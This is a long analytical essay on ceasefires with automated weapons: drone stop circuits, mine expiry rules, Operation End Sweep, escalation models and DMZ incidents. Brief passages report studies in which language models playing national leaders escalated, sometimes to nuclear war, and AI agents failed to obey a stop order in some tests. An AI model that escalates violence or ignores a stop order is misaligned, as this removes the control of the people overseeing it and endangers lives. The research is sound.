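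Cutting an AI agent's connection usually leaves it unable to act, but a drone carries its own battery and warhead and may continue without the link. Nobody can disable it by hand in flight, so the cut-off has to be on board before launch. It could be a simple circuit that makes the warhead safe when a signed order arrives or when the clock passes the time the ceasefire takes effect. The circuit could work without information about the mission, and engineers could test it separately from the AI.

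### Where machines would do better than soldiers

There is a good case that machines would stop more exactly than soldiers do. Fred Hockley's captors killed him after the surrender in 1945, and a drone would not do that to a prisoner. A drone also has none of the motives that can keep soldiers fighting, such as revenge for a friend who died that morning, a wish to avoid carrying ammunition home, or a career that depends on taking one more town.

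Soldiers also hear rumours, like the one in 1918 that the armistice had already been signed. A drone that accepts only digitally signed orders would not stop early because of a rumour, or keep fighting because somebody distrusted the news. All the drones in a force can keep the same time, whereas companies along the front in 1918 depended on officers' watches.

Even the tests of AI agents partly support this view. When they could check the signature, four of the seven models that Biyani and colleagues tested failed to stop in 1.1 per cent of cases or fewer on both sets of benchmark tasks. Nobody has measured how often soldiers in battle fail to stop, but past armistices suggest that the rate is often much higher.

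Obedience does have a drawback, since a machine would not hold back as General Haan did in 1918. A fault in a software update could also make every drone of the same type ignore the stop order, whereas one soldier's anger affects only one rifle or unit. Unlike anger, this is something an army can prepare for. Before any talks begin, it can send a practice stop order to the whole force, count the weapons that do not respond, and repair the fault.

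## Mines and other weapons that wait for a target

A practice stop order can reveal which drones fail to respond, but most mines have no receiver, so armies cannot test them this way. A mine attacks when something triggers its sensor, without anyone deciding on the attack at that moment, and it works the same way after a ceasefire as before. Mines therefore provide the longest record of automatic weapons outlasting a war. Applying that record to drones that wait on the ground is partly extrapolation, because human pilots still launch most of those drones at their targets.

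### How a mine fires

A contact mine explodes when something touches it. For a long time, the standard trigger for sea mines was the Hertz horn, a soft lead horn with a glass tube of liquid inside. When a ship bends the horn, the glass breaks and the liquid completes a battery circuit that fires the detonator (Naval Surface Weapons Center, 1975).

The mine's battery supplies no current until a ship arrives, so it does not run down while the mine waits. Seawater can still ruin the mine. Corrosion and waves had disabled most of the Confederate mines that Admiral Farragut steamed past at Mobile Bay in 1864. But the mines that closed the Dardanelles to the Allied fleet in 1915 were still in place in November 1918, and minesweepers had to clear a way for the British warships heading to Constantinople. The armistice with the Ottoman Empire, which took effect on 31 October, obliged the Ottomans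 to show where their minefields lay and to help clear them.

An influence mine reacts without contact to a ship's magnetic field or noise, to vibration, or to the change in water pressure as a hull passes overhead, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Writing U.S. Naval Operational History 1980–2010*. Its sensor stops working when the battery dies. The sensor can also respond to something other than a ship. *The Forgotten History*, by the retired Navy mine specialist Gonzales, recounts that in August 1972 solar flares disturbed the earth's magnetic field and set off more than 4,000 American magnetic mines in and around Vietnam. During a ceasefire, the same event would have caused thousands of explosions that nobody had ordered.

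The term "remotely delivered mine" describes how a mine reaches its position, so such a mine may have either kind of trigger. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty attached to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, defines it as a mine delivered by artillery, missile, rocket or mortar, or dropped from an aircraft. This includes mines dropped by drones, since a drone is an aircraft. Remotely delivered mines usually lie on the surface, and their owner may know only roughly where they landed.

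### Self-destruction, self-deactivation and remote control

*Amended Protocol II* separately defines self-destruction, self-deactivation and remote control, which fail in different ways. A self-destructing mine contains a mechanism that blows it up. A self-deactivating mine stops working when an essential component, such as the battery, permanently runs out. Remote control lets someone switch the mine off from a distance.

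A mine stays live if its self-destruct mechanism breaks. Self-deactivation is a good back-up because the mine stops working when its battery runs out, and a battery that fails too soon only makes this happen earlier. But the mine still contains its explosive and looks just like a live one, so a clearance team has to treat it as live. Remote control works only while the receiver has power and the order can get through, so a mine that relies on remote control alone stays dangerous if jamming blocks the signal.

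The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceases to control them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes if they miss. A similar rule could require an armed drone on the ground to make its warhead safe within a fixed time of losing its control link.

### Operation End Sweep

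The United States built expiry dates into the mines it laid off North Vietnam. On 8 May 1972, carrier aircraft dropped 36 magnetic mines in the approaches to Haiphong. Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam* notes that most of North Vietnam's imported war material and all its fuel passed through these approaches. The mines armed themselves after 72 hours. Gonzales puts the total over the next eight months at 108 mines of that type and more than 11,000 Mark 36 Destructors, 500-pound weapons that exploded when a metal object disturbed their magnetic field.

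The officers who planned the mining also planned the clearance. According to Melia's *Damn the Torpedoes* (1991), a history of American mine clearance, they expected North Vietnam to demand it and believed that the 1907 convention required it, although the convention's text covers only contact mines. They chose mines that a magnetic sweep alone could clear, and set most of them to self-destruct after a given time and the rest to go inert. The Navy therefore had a date by which each mine should be harmless. Laying new mines pushed the last date back, and President Nixon ordered more for Haiphong on 14 December 1972, six weeks before the ceasefire.

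A protocol to the Paris agreements of 27 January 1973 obliged the United States to remove, permanently deactivate or destroy the mines. The clearance force sailed from the Philippines the next day. Four minesweepers began work off Haiphong on 6 February, and helicopters swept the main channel on 27 February.

A magnetic sweep imitates a ship's magnetic field to set off mines. The helicopters towed either a sled that generated a magnetic field or a magnetised pipe full of styrofoam, and any live mine should have exploded behind them. The Navy had few trained pilots and few sleds, so it swept each area only after the mines there were due to have expired. It made a check sweep of a few passes where it knew that all the mines had passed their expiry dates, and planned a more thorough clearance sweep where it was unsure.

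After three days of sweeping in early March without a detonation, the American and North Vietnamese press began to comment on the lack of explosions. On 9 March one mine went off, and a camera on the helicopter filmed it. It is probably the only mine that the sweep set off at Haiphong. The lack of explosions meant either that the timers had worked or that the sweep was missing live mines, and an observer on the surface could not tell which.

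The Navy tested its minesweeping at Haiphong by sending a ship through the channel. It used the *Washtenaw County*, a landing ship whose magnetic field, noise and pressure would set off any remaining mines, and pumped about 161,000 cubic feet of polyurethane foam into the hull so that an explosion could not sink it. Six volunteers sailed it from the upper deck. The U.S. Navy's *Foam "Sink-Proofing" of LST for Test of Haiphong Minesweeping* suggests that the test may have been needed because so few mines had exploded. The ship passed through the channel eight times in April. A Navy photograph in the Naval Historical Center's *Operation "End Sweep", 1973* shows the final run on 20 June.

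Washington also used the clearance as leverage. Nixon suspended it for about a week because Hanoi was slow to release American prisoners. On 17 April the force withdrew for two months in protest at North Vietnamese ceasefire violations in Laos and Cambodia. By June, when the two governments agreed to resume, every mine had passed its last expiry date, so the American negotiators could safely promise to finish within a month. A country whose ports have been mined has little choice but to wait for the other side to clear them, unless the agreement sets a deadline that the other side cannot suspend.

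End Sweep finished in July 1973. *Damn the Torpedoes* puts its cost at nearly $21 million, more than double the cost of laying the mines, and the force lost two helicopters. The force's staff concluded that the operation had not really tested their new equipment, because too few mines were still active. Timers had already cleared most of the mines, and much of the money and nearly half a year went to confirming this.

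Insurers had demanded similar proof in Japan after the Second World War. MRFA's *The Long Tao Sweepers* (2005), a US Navy veterans' newsletter, reports that Lloyd's of London and other firms refused to insure ships bound for Japan until a technically competent organisation had certified the harbours. The Japanese had been sweeping since the war ended, but nobody trusted their equipment to find every American magnetic mine, so the US Navy swept the ports again over two seasons in 1947 and 1948.

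### The 30-day and 120-day limits

*Amended Protocol II*, in its technical annex, sets numerical limits on how long remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which are mines that a person sets off, can stay active. At most 10 per cent of all such activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. Each mine must also have a back-up mechanism that deactivates it, and the two mechanisms together must leave at most one activated mine in a thousand working 120 days after being laid.

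If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may lawfully remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 do remain, the back-up has to disable at least 990 of them by day 120. No limit applies before day 30, so all 10,000 mines could lawfully be live on day 29.

The 30-day and 120-day periods run from the day each mine is laid, so a ceasefire does not restart them. Suppose an army lays 1,000 mines a day for the 300 days before a ceasefire, and the mines only just meet the standard. The number that may still work then falls as follows.

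| Time | Mines that may still work |
|---|---|
| Day of the ceasefire | About 39,000 |
| 30 days later | About 9,200 |
| 120 days later | 300 |

These figures assume that nobody clears any mines and nothing sets them off. Most of the 39,000 were laid in the last month of fighting, which is another reason for a ban on laying to begin at signature.

The standard has large gaps. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have all joined the protocol. For remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines, it requires a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible" and sets no limit on how often that mechanism may fail. Governments tried to agree on stricter rules, but a 2006 United Nations paper on the talks lists "detectability" and "active life" as the most controversial issues. The protocol does not cover anti-ship mines, so it would not have applied to the weapons at Haiphong.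 Hand-laid anti-personnel mines need no timer if soldiers watch over them inside a marked and fenced area.

### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

The 1991 Gulf War was the largest American combat test of self-destructing mines. American forces used about 118,000, all with timers that could be set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, according to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The Defense Department put the failure rate of the self-destruct mechanism at one in 10,000, which implies about 12 failures, but a contractor clearing one of Kuwait's seven sectors reported finding 1,977 mines that had failed to self-destruct.

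Even if every American mine had landed in that sector, 1,977 failures would be 1.7 per cent of the total, or nearly 170 times the official rate. Many mines landed elsewhere, so the true rate was probably higher. The U.S. Department of Defense replied that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies, and its officials thought the contractor might have misidentified some mines. Their doubt was reasonable for one type of anti-tank mine, because the contractor reported 746 of them although the military had recorded firing only 432. But leaving out that type still gives a failure rate of about 1 per cent. The department offered no figures of its own, and its project manager for mines had visited the site and thought the contractor's records thorough and accurate.

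Test results also varied widely. The department told GAO that tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years had left none live. But an Army field manual gave an expected failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent for self-destruction, and an Army study of July 2000 found failure rates above 7 per cent for one anti-tank mine with a short timer and above 10 per cent with a long one. GAO lists conditions that make these mines less reliable, including sand, snow, slopes and vegetation, and a battlefield may have more of them at once than a proving ground does.

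A mine that fails to self-destruct may still satisfy the protocol's 120-day limit, because the limit applies only to mines that still function as mines. The mines in Kuwait probably had flat batteries after a few months, so a passing vehicle would not have set them off. The contractor's staff still treated them as dangerous, and some believed they had heard such mines explode for no visible reason more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. A mine that no longer counts toward the limit can still injure a child who picks it up.

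### Drones that wait beside the road

A waiting drone lands near a road and takes off again to attack when a vehicle or soldier passes. Russian bloggers noticed Ukrainian crews using the tactic in November 2023, according to Trench Art's *Russia's Best Drones Lie in Wait Beside the Road*. RSI Europe's *Waiting Drones* dates its widespread use to the summer of 2025, first by Russian forces and then by Ukrainian ones. The first versions were ordinary attack drones with small landing legs. Later ones added fibre-optic links and control boards that switch off most of the electronics while the drone waits.

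Battery life limits how long a waiting drone stays dangerous far more tightly than it does for most mines. Ukrinform's *'Wait-mode drones' can remain dangerous for more than one day* describes tests by an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry. In one, the battery of a waiting drone was flat after 12 hours. With the video transmitter off, a drone could still take off after 17 hours with a 2-kilogram load and fly for 5 minutes. With everything off except the receiver, it could fly for up to 13 minutes. The adviser concluded that a drone in power-saving mode could stay dangerous for more than 24 hours. RSI Europe gives a week as the theoretical maximum but says operators usually need only four to eight hours.

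If these figures hold, nearly all the waiting drones in a ceasefire area would be unable to fly after about a week, whether or not they received an order. A solar panel or a bigger battery would extend that time. The warhead remains after the battery dies, so the drone becomes an unexploded bomb at the side of a road.

A waiting drone has an advantage over a mine because its receiver stays on while its other components are off. Its pilot can order it to stay on the ground or, if it has enough charge, fly it to a collection point. But a pilot who expects to lose the drone when a ceasefire begins at noon may prefer to use it on a target at 11.30, as gun crews did with their shells before the armistice in 1918.

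If software rather than a pilot decided when a drone took off, the drone would in effect be a mine that could chase its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* already describes Russian forces as mining Ukrainian supply roads with "sleeper drones" in early 2026, although these drones had fibre-optic links and so were presumably flown by pilots.

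The legal definitions fit these drones badly. Under *Amended Protocol II*, a mine must be designed to explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle, and a drone that attacks on a pilot's command does not clearly qualify. It is also not one of the protocol's "other devices", which soldiers have to place by hand. A ceasefire text should therefore name waiting drones instead of relying on the word "mine".

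Drones also lay ordinary mines. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, reports that Ukrainian strike drones have dropped mines on highways in Russian-occupied southern Ukraine, and that this led to travel restrictions on part of the R-280 highway in May 2026. The people who lay these mines may never have been there, and the people who need to know where the mines are live under the enemy's control.

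Either army could keep better records than the artillery crews did in 1991. A drone can log the time and coordinates of every mine it drops and every place it lands, and its headquarters can store the log within seconds. Jamming of satellite navigation may put the coordinates off by hundreds of metres, though video of the drop would help correct them. Records also go out of date. In the Gulf War, Marines found that blowing sand covered surface mines and exposed buried ones.

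Each side must search to find the other's waiting drones. In October 2025 a Ukrainian brigade found several dormant Russian drones beside a road and destroyed them before they could take off, according to Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed*. Ukrainian crews also fly their own drones along the most likely ambush routes to find them, as Trench Art describes. A ban on reconnaissance flights would end these searches just as civilians returned to the roads. The parties could allow low flights along listed roads behind each side's own line and let each side blow up whatever it finds there after giving notice.

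### Expiry dates, records and the duty to clear

Negotiators could apply the idea of a last-launch time to mines. If every mine has to be inactive by a noon ceasefire, one with a 4-hour timer must land by 8 am, but one with a 15-day timer must land 15 days before the ceasefire. Few parties will wait that long, so most will have to accept that some mines remain live after the ceasefire starts, and agree on a time limit.

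Alongside the ban on laying, an expiry clause could require each side to state the latest date on which any of its mines or waiting drones can still work. That date needs a safety margin; American bomb-disposal teams, for example, wait 22 days before approaching certain mines whose longest timer is 15 days.

Self-destructing mines could also be mistaken for an attack if hundreds exploded along a front during a truce. American mines of the Gulf War type destroy themselves at between 80 and 100 per cent of their set time, so a 15-day mine laid the day before a ceasefire would explode between the 11th and 14th days. Each side should therefore announce when and where to expect these explosions.

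*Amended Protocol II* already requires the parties to record the area, number, type, date and time of laying, and self-destruction period of remotely delivered mines. They must also share information about mines in areas they no longer control "without delay after the cessation of active hostilities". The 1907 convention is weaker on timing, because its duty to remove mines begins only at the close of the war, and an armistice does not end a war.

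The protocol's disclosure rule would cause two problems in a war like the one in Ukraine. First, it refers to areas "no longer" under a party's control, which does not obviously cover a road that the party mined by drone but never held. Second, it lets either side withhold its records for security reasons, subject to reciprocity, while one side's troops are on the other's territory. If a ceasefire froze the front where it stands, Russian troops would still be in Ukraine, and both governments could keep their records secret for years.

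A ceasefire agreement can close these gaps by requiring both sides to hand over all records within a day or two. Commanders will object that a minefield map shows the enemy where to attack. The parties could instead give the maps to a neutral body, which would immediately pass on the parts covering civilian roads and farmland, and the rest later. Records of when mines were laid also help settle whether a mine that injures someone is new or left over from the fighting, a question Thailand and Cambodia disputed in November 2025.

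Even a rich army that wins its war can have poor records of its mines. GAO found that many American records of mine use in the Gulf War had been lost or were incomplete or contradictory. An automated force could also lose its logs if an air strike destroyed the server that held them. The parties could reduce that risk by depositing encrypted copies with the neutral body during the war and releasing the key when the ceasefire starts.

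The duty to clear mines falls mainly on whoever controls the ground. Whoever laid the mines must provide technical and material help, but only as far as the party in control permits. A companion treaty, the *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (UK government, 2023), asks users of explosive weapons to provide technical, financial or material help where feasible in territory they do not control. It probably covers drones that have run out of charge with their warheads intact. Neither text sets a deadline or a budget. A ceasefire agreement could set both, and name who will certify each road or channel as safe, as the insurers insisted in Japan.

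The strongest objection to expiry dates comes from armies that expect an attack. Mines with 15-day timers soon stop protecting a front, and the army behind them must then give up the barrier or lay more mines, which the ceasefire forbids. This rule hurts weaker armies most because they most need the barrier. The parties could let each side keep a fenced and guarded belt of hand-laid mines on its own side of the line, as *Amended Protocol II* already permits, while requiring all mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to expire. The belt would still kill people who crossed the fence, but its owner would know where it was and could clear it when the war ended.

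## Defences that stay on during the ceasefire

An army that gives up most of its mines will depend more on its other defences, and no commander will switch off the air defences or empty the guard posts on the first night of a ceasefire. A stop order ends attacks but normally leaves each side free to defend itself. If software runs the defences on both sides, each side's system might respond to the other's before an officer has seen what is happening. No two armies have yet fought this way, so any conclusion about automated forces is extrapolated from financial markets, wargames and the Korean border, where people still decide on every shot.

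### What each side will want to keep

Militaries automated air defence first, because defenders may have only seconds to react to an incoming missile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), an article in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, gives the example of Phalanx, a gun used as a last-ditch defence on US Navy ships. In its automatic mode, Phalanx finds, tracks and fires on a missile without waiting for an order. Both sides will need this kind of interception most in the first hours of a ceasefire, when late missiles may still be arriving.

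The other side may mistake an interceptor launch for an attack. On radar, an interceptor looks much like any other missile for the first few seconds after launch, and some air-defence missiles can also hit targets on the ground. Russia has fired S-300 air-defence missiles at Ukrainian cities, so a Ukrainian crew that detects an S-300 launch cannot assume it is defensive. Interceptors can hit the wrong aircraft too. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three airmen. During a ceasefire, a battery might make a similar mistake and shoot down a drone flown by ceasefire observers.

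Warning includes sensors and alarms, as well as signals to the other side such as loudspeaker broadcasts and warning shots. South Korean troops broadcast a warning when North Korean soldiers approach the line between the two sides, and fire warning shots if they cross it, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean military fires warning shots* (2026). In August 2026 several North Korean soldiers crossed, heard the shots and went back. But soldiers under fire cannot easily tell a warning shot from one that missed. A year earlier North Korea had called such shots a "serious provocation", according to Connor's *North Korea protests warning shots at border with South* (2025).

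Return fire carries the greatest risk, because it lands on the other side's territory and may kill people there. A counter-battery radar tracks a shell in flight and calculates within seconds where the gun is. Software could send that position straight to a howitzer. If the first shell was an accident, the soldiers around that gun would see the reply as an unprovoked attack. A paper on The Forge, an Australian military education site, lists the difficulty of telling a machine's error from a deliberate attack as one of three ways automation drives escalation.

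### The flash war argument

Paul Scharre, a researcher at the think tank CNAS, has done the most to popularise the idea of a "flash war". His *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) examines accidents with autonomous weapons, and his Foreign Policy article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018) explains the danger to a wider audience.

The argument is that faster reactions win battles, so armies hand more decisions to machines, and an army that keeps people in every decision fears losing to one that does not. Each army keeps its software secret, so nobody can test how two rival systems will behave when they meet. If an error or an unforeseen combination of rules leads one system to fire, the other responds, and the exchange may grow for minutes before anyone with the authority to stop it understands what is happening.

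Scharre takes the stock market as his model. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Trading programs had rapidly passed falling securities back and forth among themselves, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, although the cause remains uncertain. A five-second pause in trading on one futures exchange was enough for prices there to begin recovering. American regulators then tightened the market's circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading after a steep fall.

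Armies have no equivalent of a stock exchange's circuit breaker, because no institution between them can halt both at once. Defense One (2015) suggested that a person involved in the decision could act as a "human circuit breaker", and mentioned Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. But people are an unreliable safeguard. The article also cites the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

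The comparison with markets exaggerates the danger in some ways. A program can sell shares thousands of times a second, while a shell needs time to fly and a launcher runs out of missiles. Navies have used Phalanx since 1980 without starting a flash war, probably because a gun that only shoots at incoming missiles gives the enemy little to respond to. The comparison is much stronger for automatic return fire, where each reply is a reason for another. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which leaders program millions of drones with tough border policies and one violation sets off a world war. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has evidence of how likely it is.

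### Wargames with thinking machines

The first serious test of the idea was a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The researchers wanted to find out whether decisions made at machine speed could cause a conflict to escalate just as fast. Players acted for China, the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where China dominated the region and every side had autonomous systems.

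An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes a wargame in which Japan and the United States held an exercise near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. An AI system then advised China to blockade a single Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew.

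RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But the submarine was sunk after the Japanese and American players decided that China had gone too far, and its sinking caused the first human deaths in what had been a contest between machines. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that these deaths "really raised the temperature". Misunderstanding and anger seem to have mattered at least as much as speed. The fully automatic missile defences provoked nobody, which fits the distinction between interception and return fire.

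Players in RAND's game also switched their systems to more or less autonomous settings to signal resolve, so an army that put its defences on automatic during a truce might alarm its neighbour without firing a shot. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A commander who holds fire for ten minutes to end an exchange is sending such a signal, and return-fire software would ignore it unless programmed to respond.

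RAND called its work exploratory, and the results of a single game depend heavily on who plays it. Writers at War on the Rocks have since called for wargames designed as scientific experiments and repeated many times, so that the evidence is more than anecdotal. *Algorithmic Stability* reports a series of crisis games that CSIS ran as a randomised trial in 2023, which came closer to this standard. Varying the level of AI made no observable difference to the players' strategies, and players generally tried to combine several instruments of power when responding to a crisis.

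Researchers have also had language models play the leaders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which all five models escalated early. Most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action, although peaceful moves were more common. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results with twelve newer models. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), models and human experts who played the same crisis agreed on only about half of 21 possible actions.

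The simulated nuclear crises in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) are more relevant to stray shots, because the rules included accidents that could raise a player's move to a higher level of violence. The games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice raised an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 to that level. When the models de-escalated, they became less aggressive but did not make concessions. None of these studies tested an air-defence battery or a counter-battery gun, which follow much simpler rules than a language model. The studies are evidence about the advice a government might get from a language model once an exchange had started.

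### How many shots follow a stray one

A simple model shows when an exchange dies out. Suppose that each shot draws on average *r* shots in reply, whichever side fired it. One stray shot draws *r* replies, those draw *r*² in return, and so on. The total, including the stray shot, is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. If half of all shots draw a single reply, *r* is 0.5 and a stray shot leads to 2 shots in all. At 0.9 it leads to 10, and at 0.99 to 100. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and the shooting goes on until people intervene, ammunition runs out or a run of shots happens to draw no reply.

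A small change in the rules therefore matters most when *r* is already close to 1. The figures are also averages. When *r* is 0.9, many stray shots will draw no reply, while a few will start exchanges of dozens of shots. An army could go months without trouble and wrongly conclude that its rules were safe.

How fast an exchange grows depends on how long each reply takes, as well as on *r*, the number of replies to each shot. If *r* is 2 and each reply takes ten seconds, the two sides will have fired 127 shots after one minute. If each reply takes ten minutes, they will need an hour to fire the same number, and their officers will have time to telephone each other.

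The two sides can have different rules for returning fire. Suppose side A fires *a* shots for each one it receives, and side B fires *b*. After a stray shot by A, the total number of shots is (1 + *b*)/(1 − *ab*), as long as *ab* is below 1. If B fires three shots for each one it receives and A fires one for every five, *ab* is 0.6 and the total is 10. If A never fires back, the exchange ends after four shots. One side can therefore keep an exchange from growing without limit by restraining its own return fire, whatever the other has programmed, but it will receive more shots than it returns.

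In the model, every shot counts the same and *r* stays constant. In a real exchange the first death would probably raise *r*, as it did in RAND's game, and a shortage of shells would lower it.

### Four rules for return fire

The simplest rule is to intercept incoming weapons but never strike back. It sets *r* to zero for the side that adopts it, unless the enemy's software counts interceptors as attacks. However, a Patriot missile costs several million dollars and a long-range drone perhaps a few tens of thousands, so an enemy whose launchers are safe from attack can keep firing until the defender runs out of interceptors. The rule also suits cities and air bases better than trenches, because most armies have nothing that can stop artillery shells and front-line soldiers would have only their bunkers for protection.

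If an officer has to approve return fire, somebody can ask whether the first shot was a mistake. But the defender loses its best chance of hitting the weapon that fired, because a mobile launcher can drive away within minutes. Nor does approval lower *r* by itself. If standing orders demand a strong reply, an officer will approve one, and the exchange will still grow, but more slowly. Human control had another drawback in RAND's game, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. Japan and the United States kept people in charge of decisions and put machines in the line of fire, which made escalation less likely but left the initiative to China.

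A waiting time works like the five-second pause on the futures exchange. The software may prepare a reply but cannot fire for, say, ten minutes, during which an officer may cancel it. If nobody cancels it, *r* stays the same. Meanwhile, a single enemy howitzer can fire dozens of shells. The parties could let the wait lapse if more than twenty weapons arrive within a minute. But an enemy that learned this limit could fire up to twenty a minute without fear of a quick reply, and the wait would lapse in large exchanges, when it matters most.

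Capping the response lowers *r* directly, but a cap of one shot for each shot received is too high, because it makes *r* exactly 1 and the exchange need never end. A cap of one shot for every two received gives 0.5, but only if the count is right. If a radar mistakes debris for shells and records eight where there were four, the software fires four back and *r* is 1 again. A fixed ceiling, such as ten rounds an hour from each sector until a general approves more, is more reliable because it holds whatever the sensors report. However, it weakens deterrence, since an enemy that knows the most it can suffer may decide that an attack is worth the losses.

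A defender could combine these rules by fully automating interception, requiring approval for return fire and setting a fixed limit on what a local officer may approve. It would lose the chance to destroy some enemy launchers, and would lose some soldiers it might have saved. But it could adopt the combination without the enemy's agreement.

### The Korean demilitarised zone

The Korean Armistice of 1953 separated the two armies with a demilitarised zone about 240 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, but both sides keep guard posts inside it. The record of accidental fire there is the best available for testing these rules.

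At 7.41 am on 3 May 2020, heavy machine-gun bullets hit a South Korean guard post. Yang Nak-gyu of *The Asia Business Daily* reconstructed what followed from military accounts. The crew was at combat readiness within four minutes and found three bullet marks by 7.51. At 7.56 the battalion commander, who was on his way to work, ordered the post to return fire. The post had a K-6 heavy machine gun on a remote weapon station, a mounting that lets a soldier aim and fire from a control room under cover. The crew tried to fire it between 8.01 and 8.04, but the firing pin had broken and three attempts to get the gun working failed. At 8.13 the regimental commander ordered the crew to use a lighter gun, which fired 15 rounds. At 8.18 the division commander ordered the K-6 fired by hand, and it fired another 15.

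The first return fire came 32 minutes after the first bullets, and the broken pin caused 12 minutes of that delay. North Korea did not shoot back.

The South fired 30 rounds in reply to the North's four, which makes its *r* 7.5. If the North had followed the same rule, its next volley would have been 225 rounds, and the South's answer about 1,700. The exchange ended at 34 rounds because the North did not fire back, making its *r* zero. People approved every South Korean shot and had half an hour to think, so neither human approval nor delay held down the response.

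The officers could have used that time better. The South Korean military later judged the North's shots accidental, in part because the North Koreans were changing shifts, people were farming nearby and the soldiers were walking about without helmets, according to Yang's *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire*. A person can notice these signs, which a sensor that traces bullets to their source would miss. Even so, South Korea's Ministry of National Defense later called the shots a provocation in its *2020 Defence White Paper*.

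United Nations Command (2020), the American-led command that supervises the armistice on the southern side, could not determine whether the North had fired on purpose. It found that both sides had violated the armistice, the South by shooting back. South Korea's defence ministry said it regretted the finding, VOV World reported. By the UN Command's reasoning, a gun that automatically shot back in four seconds would violate the armistice whenever it worked as intended.

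South Korean weapons also go off by accident. On 28 May 2025, soldiers inspecting a K-6 machine gun fired a single round toward the North, after a similar accident that April. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Machine Gun Discharge Toward North at Western Front GOP*, the unit immediately announced the mistake by loudspeaker, and the North did nothing unusual. If the North had been using a system that returned fire automatically, it would have fired back before the announcement was over.

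In the first half of 2026, the South Korean army's 1st Corps told its soldiers to keep the K-6 unloaded, with the ammunition beside it, apparently to prevent accidental shots, The Korea Times' *Army guards western border without loaded ammunition* (2026) reported. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had not known about the order, critics complained of lax readiness, and the army ordered inspections of all five front-line corps, according to The Korea Times' *Military to inspect front-line Army corps* (2026). The rule would have delayed the soldiers by perhaps half a minute in an attack. A government may find even that delay hard to defend in public while a hostile army is across the line.

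That precaution would be harder at a post without a crew, and South Korea is planning such posts. The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* describes a guard post, due in 2029, where soldiers will be present only during operations. Radar, cameras and laser sensors will monitor the ground, and remotely controlled machine guns and grenade launchers will respond. So far the remote stations have failed only by not firing, but a machine gun can also "run away", meaning it keeps firing after the operator releases the trigger. Bosack notes that it then stops only when the ammunition runs out or a person breaks the belt. A K-6 can fire 600 rounds a minute, and at an empty post nobody would be there to break the belt.

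According to Bosack, South Korea's plan for the zone has three phases. In the first, drones, ground robots and remote weapon stations work alongside the soldiers already there. In the second, most of the soldiers leave and control the machines from a hub in the rear. In the third, the machines operate autonomously and people step in only when something goes wrong. *Defense Innovation 4.0*, from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, sets out similar stages for the country's forces in general, ending in "full automation", but does not specify whether machines would decide to shoot.

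The South Korean army is pushing the plan forward as its numbers shrink. Hwang (2026) reports in *Army plans new GOP security units as border surveillance shifts toward AI* that the first units dedicated to guarding the border will start work in October 2027. After a North Korean mine injured three South Korean soldiers in September 2026, the army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, called for robots and drones to take over dangerous missions in the DMZ. Bahk (2026) adds in *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* that Kim warned that a machine might cross the demarcation line by accident and trigger an incident. The army is considering digital replicas of the terrain for testing, which could help with navigation but cannot show how North Korean guards would respond.

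The armistice offers little guidance, because the negotiators of 1953 did not provide for uncrewed systems. In 2018 the two Koreas barred drones within 10 kilometres of the line in the west and 15 in the east, but both have since abandoned that agreement. Under Levie's rule, belligerents may do whatever the terms do not forbid, so robots would be lawful. Bosack warns that unless an agreement explicitly adopts that rule, either side may treat anything the agreement does not mention as a violation. Rules for ships and aircraft have similar gaps, according to Breaking Defense. They either omit uncrewed craft or require precautions those craft cannot take, such as keeping a lookout on duty at all hours.

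Bosack's first recommendation is therefore to write uncrewed and AI systems into the agreement before anyone deploys them, including what each may do and where. He also wants a person to make the decision in any system that can use force, and would allow autonomy only for fixed, unarmed sensors. His reasons are that defectors sometimes cross the zone and that North Korean soldiers work there with axes and other tools that look like rifles on a thermal camera. If the third phase of the South Korean plan covers the guns, it would conflict with this recommendation.

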